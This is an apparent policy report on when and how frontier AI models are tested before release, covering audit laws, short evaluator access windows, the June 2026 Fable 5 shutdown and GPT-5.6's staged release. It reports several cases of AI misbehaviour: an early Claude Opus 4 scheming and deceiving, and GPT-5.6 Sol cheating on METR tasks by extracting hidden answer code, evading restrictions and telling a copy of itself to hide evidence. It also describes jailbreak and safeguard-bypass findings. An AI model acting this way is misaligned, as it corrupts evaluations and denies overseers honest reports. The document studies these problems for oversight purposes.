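Publication lets other experts criticize a weak audit. Illinois requires the developer to publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, but the summary may be too general to reveal much. The FRONTIER Act would require the report itself to be published, with redactions. It would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. The earlier draft exempted audit reports from public-records requests. Some details need to stay secret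 because a detailed description of a jailbreak would help attackers, but the public can still learn how long the auditor had, what access it received and which tests it ran.

The most important lesson from Gujarat may be to repeat measurements, but none of the four schemes makes this routine. The draft Act comes closest, since the center could order a second audit to check the first. Each year, a government evaluator could check private auditors' work directly by attacking the safeguards of a few models they had approved. UK AISI has repeatedly found jailbreaks within hours, so it could catch some careless audits quickly. Private auditing therefore works best alongside a competent public evaluator.

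An honest audit can still have little effect. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, as saying outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A paper she co-wrote also warns that industry may capture the auditors and that audit rules may protect established companies from competition. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he considers third-party audits insufficient on their own.

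### If a government programme loses its money

Outside assessors are a useful reserve if the Commerce Department's budget is cut. Such a cut would not affect METR's donations or a commercial auditor's fees. The federal research centers do depend on public money, but much of it comes through defence contracts, so they might survive the cut too.

Outside auditors' access to models is more fragile than their funding. A White House request cut UK AISI off from new models for 17 days, despite its government backing and reputation. A similar request could shut out a private auditor, which would have no foreign ministry to argue its case. An order like the one of June 12, which barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, could also exclude some of its staff.

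Private groups may also be political targets. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The accord marks a change of attitude, but a future official with the same suspicions could make it hard for such groups to get a licence.

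A licensing scheme also needs government staff to approve and supervise verifiers. If Congress or the White House cut those staff, existing firms could keep operating for a while, but nobody would check their work or replace outdated methods. The draft Act's scheme would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The Illinois audits do not depend on a federal budget, so they would be the most secure if Congress did not intervene, but they would not replace the lost tests of unreleased models.

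If the American center closed, METR and commercial firms could probably continue some tests of hacking, sabotage and safeguards for the developers that still invited them. Developers have a reason to keep inviting testers who find fixable flaws. Classified tests would have to move to the NSA, the federal research centers or other cleared bodies. But a developer that expected an embarrassing result could stop sharing its models, and no American law in force in early December 2026 requires it to let outsiders test them before release.

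## Why does evaluation often come too late?

Developers decide when outside evaluators first see a model and when the public gets it, and they often leave only a week or two in between. Even an evaluator with enough staff to avoid a queue may run out of time. A developer may also change the model after the tests, publish its safety report weeks after the launch, or give an evaluator no access at all. The American testing agreements do not cover Chinese developers, so the US center tests their models after release. Companies also use new models on their own projects before the tests that precede a public launch.

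### Short access windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, has collected the access times that developers and evaluators disclosed. An AI model drafted the list and miclchen spot-checked it. The list leaves out models for which nobody published a figure, so it may not represent the whole industry. These are its entries for METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes in 2025 and early 2026, with one from SecureBio, a biosecurity group:

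| Model and launch | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with first access four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
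| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most large-scale risks and most evaluation methods. Only METR's access to GPT-5 began that long before a launch. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than the one to two weeks it once allowed for its lightest, automated tests. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

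Evaluation windows did not shrink steadily. The longest and shortest in the table both came after the Financial Times report and involved different developers and evaluators. But by early 2026 some evaluators still had only days.

A short testing window can keep an evaluator from giving a formal assessment, as happened with Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one version of the model on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, and Anthropic launched the model on February 5. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo specializes in testing for deception, and it has warned that models' growing ability to recognize tests could weaken such evaluations. Evaluators therefore need new, more convincing tests, which they can hardly build in a few days.

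METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

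The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR, an outside evaluator with good access, did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

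METR did not blame a lack of time. But when a model finds a new way to cheat, somebody has to read the records, close the loophole and run the task again. A schedule based on the assumption that the tests will work leaves no time for this.

Developers have a reason to keep evaluation windows short, because a finished model earns no revenue until it launches and a rival may launch first. They could give evaluators access earlier without delaying the launch, but the evaluators would then be testing an unfinished model.

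### The tested model and the released model

Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released the model in May 2025. That version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic reported the finding in the model's system card and attributed much of the behaviour to a training problem it had since largely fixed.

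Early access worked well here because Apollo's warning came while Anthropic could still change the model. But an evaluator can strongly influence a model and still know little about the version that customers use. Apollo's finding applied to the faulty version, and the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the repair had worked.

In 2025, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff made a similar complaint to the Financial Times, calling it bad practice to release a different model from the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI said the versions it tested were basically identical to those it launched. That may often be true, but outsiders can't confirm it without access to the final version.

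A model can also change after its launch without changing its name. In April 2026 UK AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial system (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck. The success on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck, and anyone still relying on the April report would have underestimated the model.

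Rapid progress makes old results misleading even if nobody updates the model. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. At that rate, the best models can handle tasks about 56 percent longer after three months (2^(3/4.7) ≈ 1.56). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a single jump or a lasting acceleration. A report that takes three months to appear may therefore describe its model accurately but give governments a poor idea of what attackers can do.

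### Safety reports that follow the launch

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. About three weeks later, it published a short model card (its name for a system card), which experts criticized for giving little detail about safety tests. A fuller account followed later in April.

Google had called the March release "experimental" and said it would publish documentation when it made the model generally available. But members of the public were already using the model, and the label did not reduce their exposure to any danger it posed. Outside experts had no detailed report they could check for gaps in Google's testing before people started using the model.

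In late August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Their open letter was organized by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks and to explain how outsiders took part in testing. The company said it was meeting its commitments. The commitments were voluntary, so the lawmakers could embarrass Google but not penalize it.

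Late publication does not prove that testing was late, because Google may have finished its own tests well before March 25. However, other governments and researchers without access to the model depend on the published report and cannot use the results until it appears.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1

UK AISI got no access to Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it to approved partners on September 1, 2026, together with the public version, Fable 5.1. According to the Financial Times, as cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organizations did get access.

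In June a British minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was among only "a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The change therefore came within three months.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the missing access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The British government did not criticize Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic".

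Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". tbreak, a technology site, reports that the company's launch announcement also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. Neither statement explains why the restriction covered a government tester. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations after a US government review, yet the British institute was allowed to test that model.

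On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked that American agencies review new models before the institute saw them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

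The policy could explain the decision on Mythos 5.1 if it already applied on September 1. The institute's work on GPT-6 Astra does not rule this out, because American agencies may have finished with that model first. But neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly said that the request was the reason, and Anthropic's motive remains unknown.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute has more overall capacity than the American one. If he is right about capacity, a test by the American institute does not fully replace the lost British test. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent safety tests mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, expected more such decisions because he thinks the US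 government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset.

McBride's prediction proved partly right that autumn. The White House request covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but the US government reversed its policy in October after talks with Britain, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan did not list all the models the institute was testing at the time, The Indian Express reports, and did not say whether they included Mythos 5.1. Even if they did, Anthropic's partners had already been using it for more than a month.

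### Chinese models with downloadable weights

The American center usually has to wait for a Chinese company to release a model before testing it. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. DeepSeek had released the oldest, R1, in January and the newest, V3.1, in August, so the results came about six weeks to eight months after release. The center later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released in November 2025.

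In the DeepSeek evaluation, the model that the center considered DeepSeek's most secure complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The center has a duty to promote American AI, so readers have reason to want a second opinion. Other researchers can provide one by downloading the same models and repeating the tests.

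DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without contacting the company. By the time the center published its results, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January.

Because customers reach a closed model through the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it, ban an abusive customer or add a classifier overnight. When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and the fix protected every user at once. A company that has published a model's weights cannot delete other people's copies, so criminals can keep using the old version even after the company releases a safer one. They can also leave out any separate classifier and train the model further to weaken its refusals.

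Finding a flaw soon after release limits the misuse of a closed model, but not of one whose weights are public. Suppose criminals misuse a model r times a day, and an evaluator discovers the flaw d days after release. If the model is closed and the developer fixes the flaw at once, there are r × d cases of misuse, so finding it in 10 days instead of 100 prevents 90 percent of them. If the weights are public, misuse continues after the discovery, and a model that stays useful for L days is misused r × L times, whatever the value of d. Only a test before release could have prevented these cases, by persuading the developer to hold the weights back or remove the dangerous ability.

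The calculation exaggerates the difference somewhat. A fix to a closed model may fail, and a late warning about an open one still helps hospitals or banks strengthen their defences. It can also lead government agencies not to use the model. Large models need expensive hardware, which keeps some criminals from running them. If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, testing them gives governments some warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

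In August 2026 the White House told AI companies that it planned to review only closed models before release, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. That would leave out open models, whose release nobody can reverse. Meta and Nvidia, both American, are developing open models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The US government has little power to make a Chinese company submit a model, but it could ask these two.

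### Models at work inside the company

A test before public release can still come after a model has done weeks of work for its developer. Employees may use it to write code or run experiments, with access to internal systems that customers can't reach. If the model sabotages that work or helps someone steal its weights, the harm happens before launch.

OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol internally while outsiders were still evaluating it. METR published its findings on June 26, 2026, almost two weeks before the public release, and they drew on incidents from that use. The model had tried to deceive people or get around restrictions at a higher rate than before, and had sometimes tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

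METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, since this suggested the company would also notice something worse. But it warned that it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator cannot tell whether this has happened by testing a finished model just before launch. It would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

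METR also depended on OpenAI for what it learned about internal use. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI did not use the review to change the report's conclusions, but cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Written risk assessments can also come after internal use has begun. Anthropic published its risk assessment of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day it announced the model. By then the company had used the model internally and given a few outside customers access for research. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the customers' access probably counted as a public deployment under Anthropic's safety policy, in which case the policy required the company to publish sooner. The author was less sure whether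 Anthropic had also missed a separate 30-day deadline for internal use.

Evaluators can partly compensate for the delay by considering how a model might develop. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it also assessed whether modest further development could make the model dangerous, since OpenAI might be using its successors internally before anyone outside the company saw them. METR considered this only a first step and said developers should ideally make such assessments themselves, before or during training.

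OpenAI has since moved some of its own testing earlier. It judged GPT-6 Astra able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended and can block its internal use. The company also isolates these models more strictly and monitors everything they do, including their written reasoning.

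## What happened to Claude Fable 5 after release and GPT-5.6 before it?

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of two sets of American models, one after launch and the other before. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after they came out, and every customer lost access to both. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and the public got the model 13 days later. Intervening before release caused far less disruption. The government did not apply a published rule in either case, and its evaluators at CAISI seem to have had little influence on the decisions.

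### Testing before the Fable 5 launch

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told government officials several times about Fable 5's planned June 9 launch and that they did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff spent "thousands of hours in total" attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. It did not break the hours down by group. UK AISI's share was probably small, since its interim results came from only two or three days of work. The US share is unknown, but Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, which could mean just before or just after launch. By June 12 no tester had found a universal jailbreak, although UK AISI had found narrower ones.

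*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before the launch. Security officials had lost trust in Anthropic over its earlier hacking model, Mythos Preview. The administration had approved 111 organizations to use it, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

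### From launch to shutdown in three days

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 after its release. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. Two sources familiar with Amazon said that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a June 11 call with White House officials about another subject, and that they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites another source who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials were relying on a private company to test a model that was already on sale. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials about Fable 5.

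The next day, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof" of a danger. Amodei replied that the bypass was too narrow to pose the risk they feared.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company received. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

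The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed government approval to offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

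The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Congress had not designed the export powers for models that customers use over the internet, and American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

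### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government's case rested partly on Fable 5's underlying abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more serious than the same gap in a weaker model's, because an attacker who bypassed them could use stronger hacking abilities.

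Officials may have had another reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said the government suspected that a China-linked group had accessed the model. Nobody has made the evidence public, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the issue with the company.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic later gave other models the same work, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

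Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, and that defenders need this kind of help from AI. Anthropic had shown her the report, so she was not an independent reviewer chosen by both sides. But the comparison with other models is the most specific evidence either side has published, and the government has not published a rebuttal.

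The comparison leaves part of the government's concern unanswered, because a bypass that produces routine results on one task might produce something worse on a harder one. Anthropic says it had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon got no further than this margin. It also says the method exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos. However, its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so outsiders cannot tell how far a determined attacker could have taken the method.

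Anthropic's response to the warning seems to have angered officials as much as the bypass did. David Sacks, who was advising the White House, said Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

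### The new classifier and the retest

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by June 16. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer can build such safeguards yet, and Anthropic had said the same when it launched the model.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". In his letter, he cited "significant progress" on the risks but left the ban on Fable 5 in place (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the approved list (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The version with fewer safeguards came back first because Anthropic could limit it to known users.

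The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic says that when an attempt gets through, the answer may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure does not show how well the classifier would stop other techniques.

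The new classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many more, so it is hard to judge whether the added protection was worth the inconvenience, especially if weaker models could already do what the classifier blocks.

CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong", even though the administration had considered the old ones, which Fable 5 had at launch, too weak for the model to stay on the market. CAISI's own account might explain why these judgments differ, but Transformer reports that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments that same month, so the public has only Anthropic's description of the result.

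### GPT-5.6 and the vetted partners

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable 5 shutdown, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, asked the company to begin with a small group of approved partners. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios describes the White House request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

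The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. UK AISI's results support that description, since GPT-5.6 Sol broke into the institute's simulated company network about as often as Mythos 5 did. Other tests were less alarming. Irregular, a private security lab, asked Sol to find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, compared with 11 of 205 for GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. According to OpenAI, Irregular judged Sol's hacking skills equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5's. In OpenAI's own tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

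The limited release of GPT-5.6 began on June 26. OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The administration hoped the delay would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments got the model, but it was unclear what made a customer eligible, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

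OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making it routine. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company described the preview as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process.

During the preview, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI also had people attack the safeguards for two more weeks. On July 7 it announced that the public would get the model on July 9.

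A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for GPT-5.6, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. The official pointed to Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, which rules out mandatory licensing.

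The official is probably right about the law, and OpenAI also called its cooperation voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's two best models off the market, and it waited to launch until the extra tests and meetings were over. A company in that position can refuse a request in theory, but refusing would be a large commercial risk.

### What the earlier intervention changed

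| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export-control order, three days after launch | Request for a limited release, before launch |
| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account; hours of talks, by the government's | Discussions over at least two weeks |
| Disruption | All users lost both models; Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days | The public waited 13 days longer than the first partners |
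| Evidence cited | Amazon's report, which the NSA had reviewed | Hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos |
| CAISI's part | Tested the model around launch, then retested its safeguards | Ran further tests during the preview |
| Published rule | None | None |

Delaying a launch is less disruptive than withdrawing a released model, mainly because nobody depends on the new model yet. OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-5.5 while they waited, but Anthropic's customers had to move their work off Fable 5 in an evening, although Anthropic's older models stayed available. The GPT-5.6 preview also gave OpenAI and the government time to test the safeguards with real users, who could report when the safeguards blocked legitimate work.

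The cases differed in more than timing, so timing alone cannot explain the calmer outcome. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, while Anthropic resisted. Officials had also spent two weeks dealing with Fable 5 before GPT-5.6 was ready. They could have acted earlier on Fable 5 too, since Anthropic had told them the launch date and let the government test the safeguards.

The government also seems to have judged the two companies' safeguards by different standards. The universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found in GPT-5.6 were much broader than the bypass that led to the Fable 5 shutdown, and the institute expected to find more, but GPT-5.6 still went on sale. The government could reply that OpenAI had dealt with the known flaws before launch, whereas Anthropic had an unresolved flaw in a public product. Without a published rule, outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason.

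One official did describe an informal threshold to Axios, saying that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its own defences. But the official did not say which tests would set that level or what a company would have to show to pass. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who now criticizes its AI policy, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics also told Roytburg and Nolan that, with no criteria to meet and no way to appeal, a company could lose access to the market because officials dislike it.

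### Did political advisers decide both cases?

Transformer argues that CAISI played only a minor part in either decision. By its account, the Fable 5 order came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. He held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the shutdown, when the order was already in force. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring the models.

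In Politico's account of the June 12 calls, Cai and Haslett also name nobody from CAISI among the participants. They list Bessent, Lutnick, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the head of export controls and several White House staff. CAISI had a larger role with GPT-5.6, because it carried out the additional tests. It is not known whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the administration adds to the suspicion that politics played a part. The company had refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed its models to be used for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and that the Pentagon declared the company a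 supply-chain risk in March. Anthropic was challenging that label in court when the export order arrived.

The government denies that the order was retaliation. Sacks said it had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute and that the administration had issued it reluctantly. The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings, so officials had technical advice, even if it did not come from CAISI. Their treatment of OpenAI also suggests they were worried about powerful hacking models in general. Axios' source on GPT-5.6 described it as "what's happening with models of that caliber".

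Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have had a sincere security concern and still have been quicker to coerce a company they distrusted. The published record supports Transformer's narrower point that senior political officials made the Fable 5 decision without waiting for a public finding from the government's specialist evaluators. It does not show that they ignored technical evidence.

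The order may also affect future testing. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that it could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. So far Anthropic has instead promised the government more access. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### A proposed scale for bypasses

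The Fable 5 dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A bypass gets a score on each of four questions:

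- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the bypass into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the flaw has no quick fix, but cannot lower it. If the answer to the opening question is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass stays at level 0.

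Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, a bypass that let a model discover it would have been rated serious, because no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today, since every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would also score at or near zero. Measuring a bypass against existing tools is sensible, because blocking help that criminals can get elsewhere does little good. A sceptic could still object that Anthropic wrote a scale on which its own disputed flaw looks harmless. Reviewers might test the bypass only on easy tasks, which weaker models can also do, and miss what it would unlock on harder ones. An evaluator with no stake in the model could reduce that risk by choosing the tasks and the comparison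 models.

Even with an agreed score, a government would still have to decide what level justifies withdrawing a model through an order like the one of June 12. Anthropic says it will immediately start work on a fix for the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which does not rule out less serious ones.

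## What would make evaluation arrive in time?

An evaluation arrives in time if testers finish while the developer can still repair the model, restrict it or hold it back. In the United States, the main rule on timing is Executive Order 14409, which offers the government up to 30 days with the models that are best at hacking but lets developers decline. The European Union's rules require more work before launch, but regulators may not receive the full results until launch day or later.

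### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026, ten days before his administration forced Fable 5 off the market. It gave the Treasury, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other bodies 60 days to set up a secret benchmark and a voluntary testing framework.

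The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA. Critics object that the same official sets the standard and applies it.

A developer can ask the government whether the framework covers a model still under development. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

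The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, not before the public launch. Testers get more time if the developer keeps the model with its partners for a few weeks, but the order sets no minimum length for that stage. Thirty days is also a maximum. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that companies do not have to wait the full 30 days, and that the order does not require them to delay a release if testers have not finished.

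The order also rules out reading its testing section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only what officials can do under the order. Agencies kept their existing legal powers, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic.

### From 90 days to 30

The draft Trump was going to sign on May 21 allowed up to 90 days. Some AI companies wanted 14, according to a CNN report cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft, which is nearly identical to the final order and already includes the clause against licensing.

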